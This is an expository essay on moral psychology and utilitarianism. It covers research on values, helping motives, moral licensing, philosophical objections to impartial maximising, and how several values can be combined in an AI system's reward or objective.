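Psychologists have tried to list people's main values. Two of the best-known lists cover moral values, and a third, by Shalom Schwartz, covers everything people treat as a guiding principle in life, including pleasure and power.

| List | How researchers arrived at it | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Moral foundations | Compared existing accounts of morality and looked for common themes that evolution might explain | Care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity |
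| Morality as cooperation | Took the problems of cooperation that game theorists distinguish and asked what would solve each | Helping family, loyalty to one's group, returning favours, bravery, deference, dividing things fairly, respecting property |
| Schwartz's basic values | Started from what individuals need, what social interaction requires and what keeps groups going | 19 values, including caring, tolerance, tradition, personal security, achievement, power and pleasure |

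Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed moral foundations theory and a questionnaire to measure its five foundations. The five-part structure often fitted answers from outside Western countries poorly. A revised questionnaire, which divides fairness into equality and reward in proportion to contribution, did better across 19 populations. If dividing a foundation in two improves the fit, the original five were probably not the basic units of morality.

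In 2019 the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and two colleagues tested his theory of morality as cooperation. They searched ethnographies, which are written records of how people live, from 60 societies for moral comments on the theory's seven kinds of behaviour. Nearly a thousand passages treated the behaviour as good. The only exception was a report from Micronesia that people admired open theft as a show of dominance. The agreement across cultures is impressive, but the researchers looked only for these seven kinds, so they could not have found an eighth. People may also approve of a behaviour without having a motive to engage in it, since a village has good reason to praise bravery even if most villagers would run away.

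Schwartz's list has the most survey evidence. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021) tested a questionnaire in 32 language versions on 53,472 people. The questionnaire measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups, and two more in most. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found evidence for all 19 values in data from 9,590 people in China.

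*Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* describes studies of a shorter questionnaire, the 21 questions in the European Social Survey, in which researchers could separate only seven values. Even for those seven, they had reason to doubt that a higher average in one country meant its people held the value more strongly.

Schwartz arranges the 19 values in a circle on which neighbouring values shade into each other, so a researcher can divide the circle into more or fewer values as a study requires. We therefore can't infer from the number 19 how many motives people have.

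#### Why a factor need not be a motive

Researchers often check such lists with factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers rise and fall together from one person to the next. Each group, called a factor, describes how people differ from one another, not what motivates any one of them.

If every parent in a survey would give up almost anything for her child, parental love would be one of their strongest motives, but factor analysis would produce no factor for it because their answers would not vary. Two separate motives could also appear as a single factor. If a strict upbringing strengthened both respect for authority and disgust at impurity, people with more of one would tend to have more of the other, even if different things triggered the two motives.

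Some of the structure may come from the wording of the questions. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2026) reports that a language model can be used to recover the value dimensions from the text of the questions alone, about as well as researchers can from people's answers. The model turns each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and questions with similar lists are grouped together. The values could still be real, since the model learned what words mean from texts written by people who held those values. But the result shows that questions can form groups just because they mean similar things.

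### Batson's four motives for helping

Questionnaires also can't show whether someone wants a thing for itself or as a means to something else. A woman who scores high on caring may want other people to be well, or she may want to avoid feeling guilty. Daniel Batson sorted motives for helping into four kinds by their ultimate goal: egoism aims at the helper's own welfare, altruism at another person's, collectivism at a group's, and principlism at upholding a moral principle such as fairness.

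Several of these motives usually lead to the same act, so Batson designed situations in which they would lead to different ones. In his best-known experiment, from 1981, participants watched a young woman, Elaine, apparently receiving electric shocks and reacting badly to them. They could offer to take her place. If they refused, some had to keep watching, while others could leave. Someone who mainly wants to end their own distress at the sight should leave if they can, because leaving is less unpleasant than taking the shocks.

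Participants who felt little empathy for Elaine mostly left when they could. Those who felt a lot of empathy mostly took her place, whether or not they could leave. Leaving would have ended their own distress just as well, so they seem to have wanted Elaine's suffering to stop.

This leaves other selfish explanations, such as a wish to feel good about having helped. Batson tested that too by telling some participants that the other person no longer needed their help. The more empathic participants were about as pleased to hear this as they were when they provided the help, although someone who wanted the satisfaction of helping should have been disappointed. A sceptic can always suggest another hidden benefit, as Sidgwick admitted about unconscious pleasure. But each suggestion has its own predictions, and the simple versions Batson tested fitted the results poorly.

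Batson also ran experiments in which altruism conflicted with the other two motives. In one, participants who felt empathy for a seriously ill child were much more likely to move her up a waiting list, ahead of children who needed treatment more. In another, empathy for one member of a group led participants to give that member resources that would have done the group more good if shared. Someone who cared only about total welfare would have done neither. A single motive of general kindness also wouldn't explain why the kinder participants acted less fairly.

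Principlism was harder to find. Batson asked people to assign two tasks, one attractive and one dull, to themselves and another participant, and gave them a coin to toss if they wanted to decide fairly. Well over half of those who tossed it still got the attractive task. They apparently wanted to look fair, perhaps even to themselves, while avoiding the dull task. When participants sat facing a mirror, about half of those who tossed the coin got the attractive task. So a principle can motivate people, but in this experiment they needed to be reminded of it.

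### A common currency in the brain

When several motives bear on one decision, the brain must combine them to choose a single action. A popular proposal in neuroscience is that it converts them into a common currency, a signal for how good each option is overall. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region low in the frontal lobes near the midline, tracks how much people want things as different as snacks and money. *Neuro-computational foundations of moral preferences* describes several studies whose authors suggest that the brain values human lives and human pain with the same machinery.

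Hutcherson, Montaser-Kouhsari and colleagues (2015), in *Emotional and Utilitarian Appraisals of Moral Dilemmas Are Encoded in Separate Areas*, looked for the conversion itself. Participants in a brain scanner rated how they felt about possible actions and, separately, how much good each action would do. They then judged difficult dilemmas that combined these actions. The emotional ratings correlated with activity in one set of regions, the utilitarian ratings with activity in another, and the overall moral judgment with activity in the vmPFC. Hutcherson and her colleagues concluded that the brain makes the two appraisals in parallel and combines them in the vmPFC.

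Amitai Shenhav and Joshua Greene had reached a similar conclusion in an earlier experiment. They asked participants three kinds of question about each dilemma: which option does the most good, which feels worse, and which is more acceptable all things considered. Answers to the first two jointly predicted answers to the third. The amygdala, which is involved in emotional reactions, responded more when the harmful option felt worse, and the researchers concluded that the vmPFC combines the emotional and practical assessments.

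The same activity could instead reflect emotion regulation, as Hu and Jiang (2014) proposed in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*. Studies of brain damage should help decide between the two accounts. If the vmPFC only combined appraisals from elsewhere, damage to it ought to make moral judgments erratic. But patients with such damage approve of harmful sacrifices more often, as though the emotional appraisal had lost its influence. Integration could still explain this result if emotional appraisals depend on the vmPFC more than calculations about lives do.

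An earlier experiment found vmPFC activity that tracked the number of possible deaths multiplied by their probability. *Neuro-computational foundations of moral preferences* points out that this product is the same for every participant, so it can't explain why people who face the same numbers choose differently. A signal of moral value ought to reflect the weight each person gives to the deaths.

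#### The case against a currency

In 2021 the neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued that the brain may not calculate economic values at all. A person can learn over time to choose sensibly without her brain representing what each option is worth. If an action turns out well, she becomes more likely to repeat it in similar situations. She can also compare options one feature at a time and stop when one option is clearly better on an important feature.

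Hayden and Niv also thought that researchers had read too much into correlations. A valuable option tends to attract attention, excite the person and prompt them to prepare an action, so brain activity that seems to encode value may reflect any of these. Preferences that shift with the wording of a question or the other options on offer are easier to explain if people work out their preferences on the spot than if they look up stored values.

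This is a strong case against treating a correlation with value as proof of a currency, but a weaker case that no currency exists, since a brain could calculate a value on the spot and still use it to decide. The consistent compromises in the war dilemma also need explaining, though a simple learned rule could account for them.

#### One signal, several values

If neuroscientists found a clear value signal in the parent's brain as she chose the music lessons, it would be a single number, but it would still come from her separate concerns for her daughter, the strangers and her promise. To learn about those concerns, the researchers would have to vary one at a time and see how the signal changed.

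The signal wouldn't even show that a person's choices fit a utility function. The person who lets a majority of her values decide ends up with preferences that form a cycle, but her brain could still produce a single signal for the winning option each time she chooses. Her motives have to come together somewhere before she acts, consistently or not, because she can take only one option at a time.

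A better test would measure the signal for the same option alongside different alternatives. If the signal stayed the same, and a given gain in one value always made up for the same loss in another, that would be good evidence for a common scale. Even then, the scale would measure how much several things matter to her. Greene and Young (2020) review research that distinguishes several kinds of value representation in the brain, and this distinction is compatible with a shared final step.

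### Balancing good and bad deeds over time

People may also balance their values across several decisions. Someone who gave to charity in the morning might feel entitled to be selfish in the afternoon, which psychologists call moral licensing. In the opposite effect, moral compensation, someone who has behaved badly makes up for it with a good deed.

In 2001 Benoît Monin and Dale Miller reported a case of licensing. Participants chose one of five job applicants, the best-qualified of whom was a white man, a white woman or a Black man, depending on the group. They then read about a different job and said whether it would suit one sex or one ethnic group better. Participants whose best-qualified applicant had been a woman or a Black man were more willing to favour men or white people for the second job.

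Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, repeated this experiment online with 932 Americans and did not find the effect. It was close to zero for ethnicity and reversed for gender, where people who had seen an outstanding woman favoured men less in the second task. A large replication of another of Monin and Miller's experiments did find licensing, but the standardised effect was 0.15, compared with 0.87 in the original. (An effect of 1 means the group averages differ by one standard deviation.) Cameron, Wilks and Nielsen (2021), in *Does helping now excuse cheating later?*, found no balancing among 96 children aged four and five.

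Early reviews put the average licensing effect at about 0.3. *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* (Kuper and Bott) reanalysed the data and produced corrected estimates of 0.18 by one method and −0.05 by another. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) found that the early reviews had included only studies whose authors expected licensing, and had left out similar studies whose authors expected one good deed to lead to another.

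Ferguson and colleagues combined 217 results of both kinds, from 31,242 participants. A good deed reliably led to licensing (an effect of 0.25) only when researchers measured bad behaviour afterwards, such as cheating. It reliably led to more good behaviour (0.44) only in studies where people agreed to a small request to help and then faced a larger one. In a separate analysis of 132 results, they found that people who had done something bad reliably compensated when they had a chance to do good (0.27), but found no evidence that one bad deed reliably leads to another.

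#### Who is watching

In *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) suggest that the results are mixed because licensing depends on whether anyone is watching. They combined 115 experiments, with 21,770 participants in total, and compared those in which someone could see what participants did with those in which nobody could. After correction for publication bias, the licensing effect was 0.51 when someone was watching and −0.01 when nobody was.

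This suggests that licensing depends mostly on reputation. Once other people think well of someone, she can behave a little worse without losing their good opinion. That would also explain why online replications, where participants aren't observed, tend to fail, though not why Xiao and colleagues found the reverse effect for gender. But the evidence for the large effect under observation is thin. It comes from 11 results with 546 participants in total, and the plausible range for the effect runs from 0 to 0.79. Few researchers had varied observation within a single study, so the observed and unobserved experiments also differed in other ways.

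*Human neurocomputational mechanisms of guilt-driven and shame-driven altruistic behavior* reports an experiment in which people gave more tokens to someone they had harmed when they felt guilty or ashamed. Guilt predicted the amount more strongly than shame did. Such giving need not come from a wish to offset bad deeds with good ones. Ross listed making up for past wrongs as a separate duty, owed to the person wronged. If people are trying to offset bad deeds with good ones, a gift to a stranger should relieve them just as well as a gift to the victim.

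Licensing is easy to reconcile with a single utility function. Suppose a woman's utility includes 10√*n* for her reputation, where *n* is the number of good deeds that others have seen her do, minus 3 for each deed she does. The first deed adds 10 to the value of her reputation, the second 4.1, the third 3.2 and the fourth 2.7, so she does three and stops. If her neighbours have already seen her do two, she does only one more, and if nobody is watching she does none. She stops because each deed adds less to the value of her reputation than the last, though she looks as if she is balancing virtue against selfishness from day to day. Someone maximising total welfare would consider how much good the next deed would do, and a good deed this morning would give her no reason to skip it unless it had used up her money or energy.

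## Whether the gap counts against utilitarianism

Few people in the experiments behaved as though they cared only about total welfare. They favoured relatives, ignored numbers, refused some trades outright and wanted more money to hurt a stranger than to hurt themselves. Some philosophers think this gap between utilitarianism and human motives is a reason to reject utilitarianism. Utilitarians usually accept that the gap exists but deny that it matters. Their critics' argument can be set out like this:

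1. People are not moved by total welfare alone.
2. They could not become so without losing much of what makes life worth living, such as love and friendship.
3. If utilitarianism is true, people ought to be moved by total welfare alone.
4. A moral theory that requires people to give up so much is mistaken.
5. So utilitarianism is mistaken.

The experiments support the first premise, but that premise proves little by itself. Most people tell lies, and that doesn't make lying acceptable. The critics also have to show that people would lose something important by changing, that utilitarianism requires them to change, and that a true moral theory wouldn't.

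### The visitor who came out of duty

Stocker (1976) argued in *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories* that a good life needs harmony between what people value and what moves them, and that modern moral theories make this impossible. In his example, you are in hospital, bored after a long illness, when Smith visits you again. You thank him warmly for crossing town so often, and he replies that he is only doing his duty. You take this for modesty, but he means it. He came because he thought he ought to, or perhaps because he knew of nobody who needed cheering up more.

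Smith has done a good thing, but he has not visited you as a friend. Stocker thinks loving someone means acting for her sake as a final goal. If a man values his wife as a source of pleasure, anything that produced as much pleasure could replace her. Adding love to the list of good things, as Moore did, doesn't help, because another person who brought him as much love could still replace her.

This objection also applies to utilitarianism's rivals, since a follower of Kant who visited out of respect for duty would disappoint you as much as Smith did.

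Some utilitarians reply that they can care about people directly. *The Alienation Objection*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, calls this <br>

the subsumption strategy, because concern for particular people becomes part of a concern for everyone. Total welfare is, after all, only the sum of how well particular people's lives go. Baker and Maguire, in *The Alienation Objection to Consequentialism*, agree that a utilitarian can be moved by the fact that an act will help her friend Joe. They even allow that she will often help Joe first, because she knows better what he needs. But suppose she is 90 percent sure that a gift would help Joe and 91 percent sure that it would help a stranger just as much. She should then give it to the stranger, and Joe could reasonably hope to matter more to her than that.

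### A standard of rightness instead of a motive

Mill and Sidgwick had already separated the standard for judging acts from people's motives for acting. Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, developed this distinction into a reply to critics like Stocker. He defends consequentialism, a wider family of theories in which the right act is the one with the best consequences. His list of good things includes knowledge, autonomy and beauty as well as happiness, and he would weigh them and add them up, so he is a value pluralist who still wants to maximise. A utilitarian can use the same reply.

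Railton describes two devoted husbands. John says he looks after Anne because people should help when they are especially well placed to, and he knows her needs best. Anne might be hurt to hear this. Juan says that he loves Linda and that it means a lot to him to do things for her. When a friend asks about needier people, and only then, he adds that the world is better for having relationships like theirs, and that people who try to save it by themselves burn out.

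Railton uses "subjective consequentialism" for the view that people should make each decision by trying to work out which act would do the most good. Objective consequentialism is only the view that the right act is the one that would in fact do the most good. Juan can accept the objective view and reject the subjective one. He looks after Linda for her own sake, but he would try to live differently if he came to think his life morally indefensible. Railton compares him to a tennis player who wins more after learning to think less about winning and more about the game. The player still wants to win, and would have given up the new approach if it had made him play worse.

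If Railton is right, premise 3 is false, because utilitarianism can be true even if people ought not to be moved by total welfare alone. R. M. Hare similarly divided moral thinking into two levels. He thought people should mostly follow sound rules and habits in daily life, including loyalty to their families, and reserve utilitarian reasoning for choosing those rules and for deciding what to do when they conflict.

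This doesn't make every loving act right. Derek Parfit imagined a mother, Clare, who gives her child a benefit when she could have given a stranger a much larger one. He thought a consequentialist could call her act wrong without blaming her, if losing the love that moved her would make things worse. By the same reasoning, the parent who bought the music lessons acted wrongly but may not deserve blame.

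Baker and Maguire find this combination hard to accept. They argue that if an ideal of love supports the mother's wish to help her child, it also supports her acting on that wish. But a good disposition can also lead to a wrong act in less emotional cases. Railton points out that someone who trains herself to respond quickly in emergencies will sometimes do worse than if she had stopped to think. She should still acquire the habit, because nobody can learn to be quick only when speed helps.

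#### Can a friendship have conditions?

Juan's love for Linda depends, in the background, on its being morally defensible. Stocker thinks that indirect strategies of this kind make sense for running an economy but not for love. He argues that someone who believes love needs a further justification can keep loving only through something like self-deception. Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, locate the problem in the conditions that govern a relationship. Baker and Maguire discuss Cocking and Oakley's example of an ambitious philosopher who befriends a famous professor to advance his career. The philosopher comes to act from real affection but would still drop the professor if the friendship stopped being useful.

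Something is wrong with that friendship, but this may be mostly because the condition is selfish. Baker and Maguire offer a version in which the condition is moral. It is set before long-distance communication, and you are an expert on a rare disease who might have to move overseas at short notice, as you and your friend both know. You won't buy a house together, but you can enjoy each other's company and help each other when you need it.

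So it matters how often the condition would require someone to leave. Juan claims that nobody could have a close relationship if everyone kept asking who needed them most. That may be true, but it doesn't settle what he should do, because he is deciding only for himself and his neighbours will go on loving their families either way. A consequentialist has to ask whether Juan would do more good with a looser marriage and more time for strangers. His point about burnout is better, because it concerns what he himself could keep up. Baker and Maguire suspect that the motives that do the most good would often be unfriendly, such as a drive to abandon one's family, make millions at a hedge fund and give the money to the poor.

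### Personal projects

Bernard Williams thought utilitarianism could also estrange people from their own lives. Many people have what he called ground projects, commitments that give their lives shape and meaning. In one of his examples, George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, can take a job developing them. If he refuses, a keener man will take it and make faster progress. A utilitarian would probably want George to accept. Williams objected that this treats George's deepest convictions as one more input to a calculation, when his actions ought to come from them.

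Railton replies that people often form their ground projects when they are young, within a particular family or class, and that someone who never questions hers gives up some of her autonomy. A committed racist has a ground project too, and the fact that he would feel lost without it doesn't justify his racism. So a project's importance to someone can't always protect it from moral criticism, but it doesn't follow that George should give up his project whenever doing so would produce slightly more utility.

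In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Samuel Scheffler proposed a compromise that lets people give their own projects extra weight. In a simple version, a person may do less than the best if the good she forgoes for others is no more than *M* times the good she does for herself and those close to her. The parent passed up 250 units for strangers to give her daughter 5, so *M* would have to be at least 50 to permit the lessons. But an *M* of 50 would also let her spend the £3,000 on a holiday for herself whenever the money would do strangers less than 50 times as much good. If *M* were much lower, she would have to do more for strangers, but the lessons would be wrong.

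Scheffler's rule is also only a permission. It implies that the parent would do nothing wrong by breaking her promise and sending the money abroad, whereas Ross would say that she owed her daughter something. Giving extra weight to one's own interests could also justify hurting people. If *M* were 2, a decider in the shock experiments would be allowed to shock a stranger whenever she gained at least half as much as he lost. Most people would want to add a rule against harming others for profit, which would need a separate defence.

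### Moral saints

In the early 1980s Susan Wolf considered the life of a moral saint, someone whose every act is as morally good as possible. A person who spends all her time feeding the hungry has none left for novels, the oboe or tennis. Wolf thought such a life would be strangely barren, and that neither we nor the people we love should aim at it. She questioned the assumption that it is always better to be morally better, rather than concluding that morality demands less than we thought.

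A utilitarian can accept much of this. A life without music may be worse for the person living it but still right, if the time and money it frees save other people's lives. Singer's conclusion about the drowning child implies something close to this, though he would also ask whether a miserable saint could keep living that way. Railton is less willing to accept the loss, because he thinks an irreconcilable conflict between a morality and central kinds of human well-being would be good reason to doubt that morality.

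Premise 4 seems most plausible when we think only about the person making the sacrifice. Utilitarianism would require the saint to give up her oboe, but a less demanding theory would allow other people to go hungry. They too would lose much of what makes life worth living, so a critic needs to explain why her loss counts against a theory and theirs doesn't. The critic could answer that she would be giving up something she owns, while they would only be going without help. That answer assumes that people have a special claim to what they already own, which a utilitarian would dispute.

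### Can evolution explain the intuitions away?

All these objections rely on intuitions, such as the sense that Smith's visit lacks something or that a mother may favour her own child. Peter Singer and Joshua Greene argue that many such intuitions are unreliable. Natural selection would have favoured love for one's own children and horror at killing someone by hand because these reactions helped people survive and reproduce in small groups, whether or not they were morally correct. Singer and Greene conclude that we should put less trust in these reactions and more in reasoning, which they think favours impartial concern. Greene's dual-process experiments are meant to support this by linking refusals to push the man off the footbridge with fast emotional responses.

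Such experiments can show that people respond to physical contact, but not that contact is morally irrelevant. The claim that it is irrelevant is a moral judgment, though an easy one to accept. Far fewer people would accept that being someone's mother is morally irrelevant, and brain scans could not show that it is.

The argument may also undermine utilitarianism. Evolution explains why people think pain is bad at least as well as it explains why they favour their children, since animals that minded pain avoided injury. If an evolutionary origin discredits the mother's belief that her daughter should matter more to her than strangers do, it also seems to discredit the belief that anyone's suffering matters, which is the foundation of utilitarianism.

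Singer can answer that impartiality is different. Natural selection would be unlikely to favour a belief that strangers' children matter as much as one's own, because parents who acted on it would leave fewer descendants. So he thinks people reach it by reason, as Sidgwick believed he had. This is a fair defence of impartiality, but utilitarians also need to defend the claim that welfare is what matters. And a belief that evolution can't explain may still have a cause unrelated to its truth. Large trading societies, for example, do better when their members treat strangers fairly.

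It seems more useful to ask whether people would stand by an intuition after learning what caused it. Someone who discovers that she gave strangers more time because a leaflet mentioned them first has a reason to reconsider. A mother who learns that parental love evolved because it helped spread her ancestors' genes will probably love her daughter no less, and she does not seem to be making a mistake.

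### Turning every theory into maximising

Some philosophers think the dispute about maximising is less deep than it looks. They use a method called consequentializing, in which they take a non-utilitarian theory, identify the acts it permits, and rank outcomes so that those acts always have the best outcomes. The parent's formula, 40*c* + *s* + 100*p*, already does this for someone who thinks promises and family ties matter in themselves.

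The ranking usually has to differ from person to person. Suppose Ann believes that she must not break a promise even to stop two other people from breaking theirs. If broken promises are equally bad whoever breaks them, two are worse than one, and she should break hers. To fit her belief, Ann's ranking has to treat her breaking one promise as worse than two other people breaking theirs. If she also thinks she must not break one today to stop herself from breaking two next week, the ranking has to depend on the date as well.

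Baker and Maguire object that such theories abandon the central consequentialist idea that what people ought to do depends on a value that is the same for everyone. They also consider a version that starts with a shared value and adjusts it for each person's "moral distance" from those affected. But then the distance is what makes it right to favour a friend, and it needs its own justification. A consequentialist could argue, as Juan did, that the world goes better when people care most about those close to them.

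If every theory can be consequentialized, nobody can object to utilitarianism just because it involves maximising. But the word "maximising" then loses most of its content, as it does in the claim that any behaviour fits some utility function. Utilitarians and their critics would still disagree about whether the parent may count her daughter 40 times as heavily as a stranger. They would also disagree about whether an act is wrong because its outcome ranks low. A consequentialist says it is, whereas someone like Ross would say that breaking the promise ranks low because it is wrong.

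Whether people share a ranking also matters in practice. Suppose two parents can each give their own child 5 units of welfare or the other's child 10, and each counts her own child's welfare 40 times as heavily. Each helps her own child, because that counts for 200 and helping the other's child counts for only 10, so both children get 5. If each had helped the other's child, both children would have got 10, and both parents would have preferred this. Parfit used cases like this to argue that common-sense morality can be self-defeating. Two utilitarians would have reached the better result without a deal. The parents could reach it too, but they would need to trust each other.

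### Utilitarians who value other things

A similar argument is going on among effective altruists, people who try to find out how to do the most good and then do it. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Greenberg and Ace argue that many self-described utilitarians are wrong about their own values. These people say that only total happiness minus suffering matters, but Greenberg and Ace think they also value their friends, their own happiness and the truth as ends in themselves. They recommend "valuism", Greenberg's philosophy of life, in which people recognise everything they value as an end in itself and balance those values.

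Greenberg and Ace ask whether you would let someone you love suffer terribly for a 1 percent chance of sparing 101 strangers the same suffering. A utilitarian should agree, since the expected number of people spared is 1.01. Greenberg and Ace doubt that anyone really finds this a good trade. They are probably right, but people might refuse because they dislike long odds as well as because of love. If someone would also refuse to let a stranger suffer for the same small chance, we could learn little about favouritism from her refusal to let a loved one suffer.

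One commenter, a utilitarian who believes in objective moral truth, replied that people can have preferences that conflict with maximising happiness, but that such preferences are irrational, like wanting to count blades of grass without enjoying it. He said he already feels comfortable investing in his own happiness and that of his loved ones because it reduces burnout. Railton's account of Juan suggests testing this explanation by asking whether the commenter would spend less time with his family if he learned that it did nothing to prevent burnout or help him do good. If he would not, he values his family for its own sake, as Greenberg and Ace claim.

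Greenberg and Ace also warn that denying one's other values can lead to severe burnout. As evidence, they say Greenberg has seen this happen several times, and they link to one person's account. If they are right, a utilitarian should agree with their advice, since exhausted people do less good.

Greenberg and Ace's most ambitious claim is that it is usually incoherent to say that only total happiness matters while denying that there are objective moral truths. More than half of the effective altruists who answered Greenberg's Twitter poll said they were not moral realists, meaning they don't believe in such truths. Greenberg and Ace ask what these people could mean by saying that they "should" put total happiness first.

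Another commenter said that philosophers have several answers. People can endorse only some of the things they value, as a smoker may want a cigarette and wish she didn't. Someone who denies objective moral truth can decide to act on her impartial concern and treat her favouritism as a temptation. That seems coherent, but it gives her no grounds for saying that a valuist who endorses both impartial concern and favouritism is mistaken.

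The practical difference may be small. The same commenter noted that welfare would dominate the reasoning of many people with several values, because it matters so much and effective altruists can do so much about it. Greenberg and Ace expect that nearly all effective altruists who became valuists would still give a large share of their time and energy to improving the world, and would feel less guilty about how they use the rest.

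### What facts about motives can establish

It is pointless to say that people ought to do what they can't. But most of the experiments show only what people don't do, not what they can't do. Railton counts an act as available to someone if she would succeed by trying, and by that standard the parent could have sent the money abroad. She has much less control over whom she loves. Human limits therefore excuse people more easily from demands to feel something than from demands to give money, which suits a utilitarian who judges acts but not motives.

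Facts about motives also affect what a utilitarian should ask of people. Suppose a campaign that asks for half of people's income persuades 1 person in 100, and one that asks for a tenth persuades 1 in 10. If everyone earns the same, the smaller request raises twice as much. It would still be right by the utilitarian standard for anyone to give more if that did more good.

Whether people's motives are evidence about the correct moral standard depends on what makes moral claims true. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that if there are objective moral truths, the correct view would probably strike most people as very strange. People might believe it without feeling motivated to act on it, or avoid learning it in case it did motivate them. For example, a man might suspect that after years of reflection he could no longer justify favouring his partner over strangers, and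 still buy her a birthday present. On this view, we should expect a large gap between motives and morality, so finding one is only weak evidence against utilitarianism.

If what is right for a person instead depends on what she would want after careful reflection, her motives matter much more, because her reflection starts from them. A parent who learned all the facts, thought them through and still put her daughter first would be making no moral mistake. The experiments on giving and pain provide little evidence about this, because they measured what people chose without asking what they would still want after long reflection. Baron and Leshner came closer to testing it when they asked people to look for exceptions to their protected values, after which people called fewer of those values absolute.

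## Building several values into an AI system's objective

Engineers who train an AI system often have to decide how much promises, family and strangers should each count, because many training methods need a number that measures how well the system is doing. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, observes what happens and receives a number called a reward. It learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time. AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi, got +1 for winning a game, −1 for losing and 0 for every move before the end.

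The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, received over time. This is close to the claim that people maximise a utility function, except that the utility has to be a sum of rewards received over time. If Sutton is right, a designer who wants a system to respect several values needs only one reward.

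### Is one reward enough?

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), including Sutton, later made a bolder claim in *Reward is enough*. They suggested that intelligence itself can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger still has to recognise nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead rivals who might steal them. This claim is about where abilities come from, while the reward hypothesis is about which goals a reward can express. But they also said that one reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives, as well as different attitudes to risk.

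In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied that a system with several objectives should receive a separate score for each. They accepted that a single reward could produce some abilities, such as imitation, but thought it was a dangerous way to build a very capable system.

One biological argument against using a single reward is that pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days, so the two could not both feed into it. This doesn't follow, because a single reward could penalise pain heavily at once and penalise hunger more and more as the body's reserves run down.

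The argument about changing priorities is stronger. A system trained only on one combined score has no record of how each objective contributed to it. If its users decide that privacy matters more than they had thought, it has to learn again from new rewards. A system that received a separate score for each objective could have learned several ways of behaving in advance, and could switch between them almost immediately.

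### Three policies for private data

Vamplew and colleagues also point out that a weighted sum can never select some reasonable compromises. Suppose an AI assistant that answers questions about a company's customers can share everything it knows, share a summary, or refuse to answer. These policies score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on helpfulness and privacy. Whatever non-negative weights the two values are given, sharing everything or refusing to answer will have a higher weighted sum than the summary, unless both weights are zero.

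Scalarisation means turning scores on several objectives into one number. The simplest method gives helpfulness a weight of *w* and privacy a weight of 1 − *w*, then adds the weighted scores. Sharing everything scores 10*w*, the summary scores 4 and refusing scores 10(1 − *w*). The scores for sharing everything and refusing always add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more, and no choice of weights gives the summary the highest score.

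Other rules do select it. In the table, *h* is helpfulness and *p* is privacy.

| Rule | Share everything | Summary | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights: 0.5*h* + 0.5*p* | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Square roots: √*h* + √*p* | 3.16 | 4 | 3.16 |
| Maximin: the lower of *h* and *p* | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Soft maximin: −e^(−*h*) − e^(−*p*) | −1.00 | −0.04 | −1.00 |
| Bounded targets: count at most 4 points of each | 4 | 8 | 4 |

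Every rule in the table produces one number. The summary wins under the last four because, unlike a weighted sum, they count a gain for more when it goes to a value that is doing badly. The example is therefore an objection to weighted sums but not to the reward hypothesis. The shape of the rule also matters for modelling people, because the average answers in the war dilemma followed a curve with roughly the same square-root shape. A weighted sum would have missed the compromises that most participants made.

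Maximin ranks policies only by their lowest score, so it would rank a policy that scored (4, 9) no higher than the summary. Soft maximin would rank that policy higher because of its extra privacy. But soft maximin's rankings depend on how the designer scales the scores. If the exponents are −0.05*h* and −0.05*p*, the summary scores −1.64 and the two extremes score −1.61, so the summary again ranks below them. The designer still has to decide how much helpfulness a unit of privacy is worth.

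Letting the assistant choose at random adds a further complication. Tossing a coin between sharing everything and refusing gives an average of (5, 5), which is better than the summary on both values. Under the square-root rule, the toss scores 4.47 if one averages before taking the roots, which beats the summary's 4, but only 3.16 if one takes the roots first, because each outcome scores 3.16. Averaging first seems right for something like a delivery van's fuel use over a thousand trips, but wrong for privacy, since a customer whose medical history has leaked gains nothing from the assistant's silence about somebody else.

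### Which goals a reward can express

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. It represents a goal as preferences over histories, which are records of everything the system observes and does, and over gambles between histories. If these preferences are complete, transitive and continuous and satisfy independence, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives each history a utility. The reward for each step can then be the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far.

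This works, but the reward may depend on everything that has ever happened, which a real system might be unable to store. Most reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest experience. Bowling and colleagues proved that a goal fits a reward of this kind if and only if it also satisfies a fifth axiom. The utility of an experience *t* followed by a history *h* must then be

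*u*(*t*, then *h*) = *r*(*t*) + *γ*(*t*) × *u*(*h*),

where *r*(*t*) is the reward for *t*, and *γ*(*t*) is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much everything afterwards counts. An experience can therefore make the future matter less, but it can never reverse which of two futures is better.

Many ordinary moral aims cannot be expressed by a reward that ignores what happened earlier. Suppose a system decides whether a volunteer helps her family or strangers on each of two days, and the designer wants her to help each group once, in either order. The second day's reward must be higher for helping strangers if she helped her family on the first day, and higher for helping her family if she helped strangers. A reward that ignores the first day cannot meet both conditions.

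The problem disappears if the system records whom the volunteer helped first and the reward can depend on that record. The reward also needs such a record to represent several of the duties on Ross's list, because whether someone should repay a favour, keep a promise or make up for a wrong depends on what happened earlier.

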